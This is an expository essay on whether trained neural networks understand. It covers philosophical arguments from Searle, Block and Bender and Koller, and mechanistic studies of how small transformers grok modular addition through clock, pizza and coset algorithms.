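Changing one word could greatly change people's answers. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said the stew gets colder. Guessing would give about 50%, so almost everyone must have read the stew scenario differently. They may have reasonably assumed that a person who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat it, so some of these answers are wrong only on a very literal reading.

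Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the match inside the models. For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, such as from north to south, and therefore the answer. They wrote three others that changed only irrelevant content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They measured how each kind of variant affected the model's answer through each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. This let them rank the heads by whether they responded more to content or to abstract structure.

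Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match with human answers. Switching off the most abstract ones weakened it less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held when the researchers pooled results from 15 models. This was partly bound to happen, because if people do better on one of two questions with the same structure, only something that registers content can predict the difference. The comparison with random heads is more informative, because the abstract heads could easily have mattered more than random ones. The evidence about people is indirect, since the researchers switched off heads only in the models.

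Most people make content-sensitive errors about ordinary kitchens even though they understand them, so such errors don't prove a lack of understanding. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that the same people can step back and see their mistake, which means they have the abstract knowledge but often answer without using it. We can still ask whether a particular answer came from pattern-matching or understanding, but we can't use that distinction to sort whole systems into two classes. If humans are past the threshold, their errors are also awkward for the threshold view, which implies that odd failures stop after the last change.

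The results for the strongest models do not rule out the threshold view. These models made fewer of these errors than people did, and their answers matched people's less closely, which would fit a shift from patterns towards rules. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that these models work more abstractly, but they did not inspect the models' internal mechanisms.

### Sharp changes within a graded whole

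A defender of the threshold view can accept that understanding comes in degrees. Density also comes in degrees, yet it changes abruptly when water boils. Similarly, a network's understanding of orbits could be a matter of degree and still improve abruptly when the network replaced a fitted curve with an ellipse. On this view, only the number of subjects a network understands and how widely its methods apply vary gradually. Each subject could still have its own sharp change from heuristics to a rule.

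Freeborn's account places no limit on how quickly a system can come to meet the four conditions, and Freeborn remarks that learning systems can "quite suddenly coalesce" around better models. So even if understanding comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that it develops gradually.

Abrupt gains in individual skills don't establish the threshold view, which requires one change that covers everything. In Zhao's model, each skill appears abruptly while overall progress stays smooth. A general jump would require most skills to appear at about the same time, but some subjects may have no simple regularity that the network can represent.

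The claim that each piece changes sharply is also unclear, because it depends on what counts as a piece. Addition in Claude 3.5, for example, uses separate mechanisms for the rough size of a sum and for its last digits. If we divide a skill finely enough, we can probably always find a component that is either present or absent, but then the claim is true almost by definition.

A better version of the threshold view might place the final change in how a network chooses among its mechanisms. A network could learn its rules one at a time and later learn, all at once, to follow a rule whenever a heuristic disagrees with it, which would improve its performance in many subjects together. Beckmann and Queloz regard the ability to override heuristics as distinctively human and describe only scattered signs of anything similar in language models. But people have this ability and still missed 29% of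 Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, so the ability probably comes in degrees too.

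## The view that no change in training produces understanding

The threshold view and the graded view share the assumption that training can produce understanding. Sceptics reject it because they think understanding requires something that training on data doesn't provide. Four well-known arguments for the sceptical view each rest on a different requirement: meaning, the right inner process, contact with the world, and knowledge of more than correlations.

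### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a person who reads no Chinese, locked in a room with a set of rules in English. People outside pass in stories and questions about them, all in Chinese. The person identifies each symbol purely by its shape and follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell the answers from a native speaker's, yet the person doesn't understand a word of the stories. When the same person answers questions about stories in English, they know the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers.

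The person does what a computer does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argues that the program lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. On this view, the symbols in a program mean something only to the people who write and use it.

Training changes a network's weights, which in Searle's terms only gives the person in the room a new rule book. If the old book listed the answers to particular sums and the new one gives a procedure that works for all of them, the person could get every new sum right without realizing that the symbols stand for numbers. On this view, a network that has grokked addition would be no closer to understanding it than one that has memorized the table. Searle argues that making the program more like a brain wouldn't help either. He considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese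 speaker's brain, then replaces the program with a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he argues that a computer's understanding is zero, whereas Freeborn's scale puts only memorization at zero. Searle accepts that machines can understand, since brains are machines, and thinks an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would understand too. It would understand because of its physical make-up, which training a program doesn't change.

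The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, defenders of this reply think the example makes us focus on the wrong agent. Searle answers that if the person memorized the rules and did all the work mentally, the whole system would be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

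Some defenders respond that the person would now contain two subsystems. When asked in Chinese what the last Chinese story was about, the person correctly answers that it was about hamburgers, but has no idea when asked in English. Searle replies that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggles follow which, and that defenders are assuming it understands. But his description of the subsystem also assumes the point in dispute. People are unaware of much that goes on in their own brains, so the person's ignorance doesn't prove that no process inside them understands.

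The example also relies on an intuition about something nobody has experienced. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word it produces. A person doing one operation a second by hand would take about 4,400 years per word. It is hard to judge with confidence what such a system would understand by picturing someone with a rule book.

### Block's table of conversations

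In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His counterexample is a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types out the next line. After each reply, it searches again for a conversation that matches everything so far. Its answers are always sensible, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

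In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. In both examples, the performance reflects someone else's intelligence and doesn't come from the right kind of inner process. Block doesn't define that process beyond suggesting that it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

An obvious objection is that the table couldn't exist. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

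The numbers matter more for networks that people have built. On Block's figures, it takes about 50 bits to pick out one of 10¹⁵ replies, so a table with a reply to each possible opening sentence would take 5 × 10¹⁶ bits. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, or about 1/45,000 of what that table needs. A computer scientist who blogs as kripken similarly argues that language models train on far more text than they could store, and chess networks on far more games, so both must do something other than look up answers.

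A network too small to store every possible conversation might still use heuristics. Block suggests a smaller machine that combines a limited store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which looked for keywords such as "father" and gave a stock reply. This might be enough to match most people, who get bored and ramble in long conversations. For a small task such as addition mod 113, a network could store every answer in a table and never make a mistake. Researchers have to look inside the network to rule out such a table, as they have done by reverse-engineering networks trained on modular addition.

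Block's argument therefore doesn't support the sceptical view as strongly as Searle's does. Block expects that if anyone builds an intelligent machine, it will have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own. Training could produce a change from stored answers to a general method, which is the kind of difference Block thinks matters. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games, so it can't have been echoing human players as Jones did. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes that the inner process is what counts and argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence.

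### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, ask what a system can learn from text alone. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants someone to open. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text is never given the i in any pair.

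In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and the speaker asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

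Bender and Koller argue that training on more text wouldn't help, because text doesn't contain the information needed for understanding. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) objects that later papers have cited this as a flaw in particular models that better training might fix, when it is a claim about what can be learned from text in principle. If the claim is correct, no transition during training on text could produce understanding.

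Bender and Koller accept, however, that a system might learn some meaning from different data, such as text combined with photographs, or programs combined with their inputs and outputs. Searle would disagree, because he argued that a camera would only send more uninterpreted symbols into the room. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the most powerful language models now process images or sound as well as text. The octopus argument therefore doesn't directly apply to those models. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) concludes that the argument is at most a good reason to train models on several kinds of data.

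Even for text alone, Bender and Koller were too pessimistic about arithmetic. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that small transformers have since learned to add. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could consider many theories of life above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages, much as Kepler did with Brahe's observations.

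From form alone, a network can learn the whole structure of modular addition but not what most of the symbols stand for. Suppose it sees the complete addition table mod 7, with a meaningless symbol in place of each number. It can work out which symbol is 0, because adding 0 changes nothing, but it can't work out which is 1. Doubling every number mod 7 turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2, which is also true, and the same holds for every other equation in the table. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 6 works equally well, so six labellings fit the table. For a prime p, there are p − 1.

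The ambiguity disappears if we add a different kind of text, the multiplication table written in the same symbols. Only multiplying by 1 leaves every number unchanged, so the table shows which symbol is 1, and repeated addition then identifies the others. We might not have expected more text to do this, given the octopus example. The network still can't learn from the tables that people use these numbers to count coconuts, but the tables show that we can't assume in advance how much a large and varied body of text leaves undetermined.

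Keller and Eisenmann describe a case where contact with the world seems to matter in practice. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what they believe is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed when the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. This may be because a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. But many of the errors disappeared when other researchers spelled out what such details implied, so more text could fill much of the gap.

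### The argument from correlation

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) mainly criticize the idea that networks are mysterious. They argue that people built networks, know what they are for and chose the function they should approximate. They add that experts understand other systems whose behavior we can't predict, such as pendulums. kripken quotes two further claims from the preprint, that networks are statistical models that "can only but provide correlations" and that, like databases, they only house data.

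On this view, networks lack causal knowledge. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but holding up the needle won't prevent one. A system that knew only the correlation could forecast the storm without knowing what would happen if someone moved the needle. Better training on the same records might not help. The probability of observing x and y together equals both P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. The first form fits x causing y, and the second fits y causing x. A network could therefore match the observations perfectly without learning which variable causes the other.

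The main reply is that a training objective doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. kripken uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. Two chess programs can have the same goal and run on identical computers even though one looks up memorized positions and the other calculates three moves ahead. An opponent could beat the first by steering the game into unfamiliar positions, and the second with a threat that takes four moves. With a neural network, we choose the goal and the wiring, and training finds the algorithm. The blogger segyges likewise describes training as a search that produces a solution without our knowing what it is. Keller and Eisenmann argue that people who infer from a simple training objective that a network only memorizes misunderstand optimization.

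kripken also cites proofs that large enough networks can carry out any algorithm, if they run repeatedly and use their earlier output. These proofs show what networks could do, not what training leads them to do, and kripken acknowledges that nobody knows whether training can reach all of these algorithms.

Modular addition makes the claim about correlations easier to assess. If we choose two numbers from 0 to 6 at random, knowing only one of them doesn't help us predict their sum mod 7, because all seven answers remain equally likely. A network that tracked only correlations between single inputs and answers would therefore do no better than chance. The claim could be broadened to include correlations between the pair of numbers and the answer, but every rule is a correlation in that sense, so the claim would no longer distinguish pattern-matching from anything else.

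The causal version is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the training data rather than the networks themselves. AlphaZero chose its own moves and learned from the results, so it wasn't limited to passive observation. Language models train on descriptions of experiments, including what happened when somebody intervened. Researchers can test whether the models use this information to answer new causal questions.

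### Which of these disputes evidence could settle

No experiment on a network could refute Searle's argument, because he already grants that the answers could be perfect and that the rule book could contain any mechanism. One critic objected that we judge other people's understanding only by their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Research on the brain might matter if it showed which physical processes produce meaning, but research on training wouldn't. Someone who agrees with Searle can still expect a final, sharp change in how networks work that greatly affects their abilities, but would refuse to call the result understanding.

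Bender and Koller's position is partly a definition and partly a prediction. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that their definition rules out understanding in systems that handle only form, so no test score could count against this part of their position. Bender and Koller considered the possibility that models trained on separate texts in two languages could learn to translate as accurately as models trained on matched translations. They would conclude from this apparent counterexample that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But their prediction that a text-only system will eventually show that it doesn't understand can be proved wrong, as their prediction about arithmetic was.

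Evidence is most useful for assessing the points made by Block and by Guest and colleagues, since both concern what happens inside a network. Finding a general procedure in one network would refute the claim that networks can only store data. It wouldn't show that other networks work the same way, or that such a procedure is enough for understanding.

The part of the dispute that is about words could end without a new discovery. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (*Has AI Succeeded?*, 2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. If people come to use "understand" for language models as freely as they use "smart" for phones, the sceptical view will sound odd, but the change in usage will not weaken Searle's argument.

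## What a network computes once it has learned modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of a small transformer that had grokked addition mod 113. They found that it had learned a general method rather than memorized a table of answers. The transformer turns each number into a set of angles, uses trigonometry to add the angles, and compares the result with every possible answer.

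The network had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by 512 simple units called neurons. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs, with weight decay.

### Adding by turning

Adding hours on a clock face is modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1. Each hour turns the hand by 30°, and a full turn brings it back to where it started, so sums above 12 wrap around without a separate step.

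With 113 numbers on the face, one step is about 3.2°. The transformer uses several such clocks at once, and their hands move at different speeds. On the clock with frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k steps. The number a therefore has the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113 in radians. The computation goes as follows:

1. For each frequency it uses, the network converts a into the coordinates of the hand's tip, x_a = cos(w_k a) and y_a = sin(w_k a). It does the same for b, which gives x_b and y_b.
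2. It combines these coordinates to get those of the summed angle, using two trigonometric identities. The first coordinate, cos(w_k(a+b)), equals x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b. The second, sin(w_k(a+b)), equals x_a·y_b + y_a·x_b.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is 1 if the hand points exactly at c and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

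We can follow this by hand for 5 + 4 mod 7, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 1, each step is 360°/7, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network uses coordinates, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2.

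The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the possible answers only graded scores. Frequency 1 gives its highest score to 2, but it also gives fairly high scores to the neighbours 1 and 3, which get lower scores from frequencies 2 and 3. Only the right answer gets the maximum score from all three frequencies, and every wrong answer gets exactly the same total.

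There are 56 distinct frequencies mod 113, and the transformer used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer 8 away scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. Small errors in the weights could easily reverse that order. With frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away on either side, score about 2.6, which is a wide enough margin for an imprecise network to be right every time.

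### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues' first evidence was that the network's weights and activity were periodic. They split the weights that represent the input numbers into waves of 56 frequencies, and only six had a significant size. Later parts of the network made significant use of five frequencies. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a stored list of answers.

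They then looked at the last step, the 113 × 512 matrix that turns the neurons' activity into scores. Its rank was approximately 10, so it responds almost entirely to activity along ten independent directions. These correspond to one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million (113³) final scores.

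Individual components also fitted this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The attention layer helped supply the multiplication that step 2 requires. Attention normally controls how much information the network takes from each input. Here, those amounts varied as waves in a and b, and they multiplied representations that were also waves.

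The most direct evidence came from altering the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network had no other working method.

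The account leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained. The rest looks more like noise than a hidden part of the method, because replacing the real scores with those from the five-cosine formula reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

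### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call this method the clock algorithm and argue that similar networks often use another, which they call the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average is a point somewhere inside the circle, and the network uses the direction of that point from the centre.

The four ways to make 2 mod 7 show why this works:

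| Sum | Angles at frequency 1 | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51° and 51° | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 103° | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 206° and 257° | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 154° and 309° | 231° | 0.22 |

Since 51° and 231° are opposite directions, all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other six answers has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The network only has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication. Each neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a pair of neurons can easily compute an absolute value.

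This method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The clock score cos(w_k(a+b−c)) becomes |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so it depends on the difference between the numbers as well as their sum. Other frequencies can compensate, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. For 3 + 6 mod 7, the right answer has a score of only 0.22 at frequency 1, but adding the scores at frequencies 2 and 3 gives a total of 1.75, the same as for 4 + 5.

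Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added numbers mod 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both inputs equal weight, which removes an easy way to multiply. When they isolated single circles in the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention settings between these two, and the clock formula replaced the pizza formula as attention became stronger. In wider networks, this change required stronger attention.

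Both methods start by arranging the numbers in circles, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail. Nanda and colleagues' evidence is strong for the networks they examined, but we shouldn't assume that every network that adds correctly uses the same method.

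Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the input to each group as a whole. In Zhong and colleagues' saved clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks. The exception was a design that kept the two inputs in separate slots, and its neurons needed four dimensions.

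However, the two saved networks differ in their output. On Zhong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, 0 means that the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85. The disagreement is therefore partly about which stage of the computation should define the algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as versions of a more general one. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several remainders together can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network that adds mod 66, the output of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the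 remainder after division by 6. In a network that adds mod 113, no frequency sorts the numbers into exact classes like this, because 113 is prime, but each still gives similar values to certain groups of numbers. The right answer is the number that belongs to the favoured group at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, if p = 113 and six frequencies are chosen at random, there is a 90% probability that the right answer will score higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. If p is ten times as large, the addition table has a hundred times as many entries, but eight frequencies are enough.

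### Rearrangements instead of numbers

The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition mod p, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters, so a network can't treat the two inputs alike.

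Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on this group and 100 on the 720 rearrangements of six objects. Every network had at least two neurons that registered whether the combined rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. With five objects, this narrows the candidates from 120 to 60. Other neurons sorted the rearrangements into equal-sized classes called cosets, such as all those that put object 2 in place 4.

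A neuron can test for membership in such a class by adding two values that cancel only for members. For object 2 to end up in place 4, the first rearrangement must put it in some intermediate place, and the second must move whatever is in that place to place 4. The neuron assigns the five possible intermediate places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first rearrangement and the opposite values for the second, so the two values add up to zero exactly when the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and together they identify the final arrangement.

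This account predicts that the network would do better if each neuron's output were replaced with the absolute value of its input. An ordinary neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, so it misses half the cases where the values fail to cancel, and the network needs extra neurons to detect them. When Stander and colleagues made the replacement, without any further training, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

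Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had earlier used the same set-up and concluded that the networks represented each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Stander and colleagues argue that most of that evidence fits an explanation based on cosets equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the rest. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) write in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that later work by Wu and colleagues reconciled the two descriptions.

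Jeong and colleagues show that we can calculate in advance what kind of representation a network will need. For combining rearrangements of five objects, they calculated from the table alone which 16 of the 120 possible dimensions were sufficient. When they confined the network's input representations to these dimensions, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they instead used dimensions that can't distinguish all the rearrangements, the network never generalized. In one such case it got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, exactly the number they had calculated. For modular addition, the same construction gives the sine and cosine of a single frequency. The circles therefore follow from the symmetry of the addition table, though the calculation doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use.

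### How a network comes to use particular frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces that choice to the random starting weights. It studies a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, that adds mod 23. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves of different frequencies, so each neuron's input and output weights start as random mixtures of all 11 frequencies.

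While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the others. How fast it grows depends on its current size and on how well the neuron's input and output waves are aligned. An input wave shifted by an angle φ and an output wave shifted by ψ are aligned when ψ = 2φ. The factor of 2 comes from multiplying cos(w_k a + φ) by cos(w_k b + φ), which produces a term in w_k(a+b) + 2φ. Training gradually aligns the waves, which speeds up the growth. A frequency that starts out relatively large and well aligned soon outgrows the rest, until the neuron's weights are almost a single wave. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets. This may explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks ended up with different frequencies.

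Each neuron on its own gives a distorted score, because its output includes terms that depend on its particular φ. In a wide network, the neurons that share a frequency have shifts spread evenly around the circle, and these terms cancel out. For an idealized network with balanced frequencies and neurons that square their input, He and colleagues prove that the score of candidate c is proportional to

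−1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]),

where each square bracket equals 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5. The candidates 3 and 1, which are 5 + 5 and 4 + 4, score 0.75, and the other four score −1. This is less tidy than the clock's equal scores for all wrong answers, but the right answer always wins.

The main analysis covers networks trained on every pair, so it explains grokking less fully than it explains which frequencies win. In separate experiments that used 75% of the pairs and weight decay, the same competition occurred during memorization, and weight decay later removed the losing frequencies.

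### Does the algorithm amount to understanding addition?

By Freeborn's four conditions, a clock network understands modular addition quite well. The circles are a model of the table, the input and output layers connect the model to the symbols, and the network uses the model to derive answers that were not in its training data. The clock algorithm also passes the robustness tests from the section on the graded view. Swapping a and b, or raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount, leaves a+b the same mod p, so every score stays the same. In a pizza network with few frequencies, the right answer still scores highest after the second change, but its lead may change.

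The understanding is also very narrow. The network has no representation for a 114th number and no way to change p. It also doesn't contain the ordinary order of the numbers. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, and each of the other four circles has its own order. As the mod 7 example showed, several labellings fit the same addition table, and nothing in the network's task singles out 1 as the unit for counting. A child who understands addition can explain why 5 + 4 is one more than 5 + 3, but the network has the structure of the operation without this connection to counting. If understanding consists of grasping connections, the network has grasped all the connections within the table but none to anything outside it, though Searle would deny that it understands even the table.

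The algorithm also makes it harder to contrast approximate methods with real rules. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, which makes it a heuristic. The three main circles together reached 91.4%, and all six circles in the network's input representation reached 100%. Heuristics that fail on different pairs can therefore combine into a rule that works for every pair.

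### How much depends on which algorithm it is

Clock, pizza and cosets are all general methods, so the choice between them makes little difference to whether these networks have gone beyond memorization. Neither side in the disputes suggests that the networks only store answers. The conclusion that they do more than memorize is more secure than any detailed account of their method, because careful researchers have twice described nearly identical networks differently.

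The details matter more for predicting mistakes. If noise or damage disrupts a pizza network, we should expect it to fail first on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its main circles. A clock network should not show this pattern, and neither should a table with randomly scattered errors. Two networks can therefore both score perfectly on the test set and still differ in which pairs they would get wrong if disrupted.

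Whether a network's method changes in kind also depends on how finely the method is described. If the clock and the pizza are different in kind, then gradually strengthening the attention produces networks that use one, networks that use the other, and some that mix the two, all with perfect accuracy. Under McCracken and colleagues' broader description, these networks all use one method, and the only change in kind is from stored answers to a rule. The threshold view depends on the broader description, because under the narrower one a network could change in kind without understanding addition any better.

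## Whether the change is sudden in training time

In a typical grokking run, test accuracy stays near chance for thousands of steps and then climbs to almost 100%. The network might find the rule all at once, or it might build it slowly, with little effect on test accuracy until near the end. To tell which, we have to measure how the rule develops inside the network while test accuracy is still low.

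### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues could do this because they knew that their finished transformer added mod 113 by turning numbers into angles at five frequencies. They went back through training and measured how much the unfinished network relied on those frequencies. At each point, they took the scores it gave to the 113 answers for every pair of inputs and split them into waves of different frequencies. They then calculated two losses:

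- Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It is low if the general method would answer well by itself.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training pairs, so it is low if the network could still answer those pairs from memory.

Both are progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. They divide the training run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which takes a single step in these runs.

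| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the same training answers right, but relies less and less on memory. The general method improves at the same time, but the test loss hardly changes until cleanup, when it drops as weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers. The jump therefore comes after the general method has formed. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports something similar for division mod 97, where the regular patterns of the finished network appear in a fuzzy, partial form well before accuracy rises.

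However, some changes inside the network are not smooth. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly during circuit formation, then steeply during cleanup, when the weights also concentrate sharply on a few frequencies. Restricted loss starts to fall faster around the time of the jump, so the mechanism is still improving then.

The two measures can also be computed only after training has finished, because nobody knows before then which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

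The jump is also less sudden than it looks on the usual logarithmic time axis. Cleanup lasts over three times as long as memorization, but on an axis that starts at epoch 1 it takes up only 4% of the width, compared with 76% for memorization.

### Hidden progress without memorization

Removing memorized answers can't be the only cause of sudden improvement, because networks with nothing to memorize also improve suddenly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to determine whether a few particular digits in a string of 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. The networks had to learn which digits mattered, and they received new random strings at every step. In most network designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

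Training strengthened the connections to the right digits little by little, although the process looks like a random search that eventually finds them. In a random search, some runs would get lucky early, but none of a million trials succeeded near the start. When Barak and colleagues restarted a network from the same initial weights with different strings, it took about as long as before. The largest change in any weight since the start grew steadily while the error rate was flat, and this measure could be used to distinguish real learning from training on noise.

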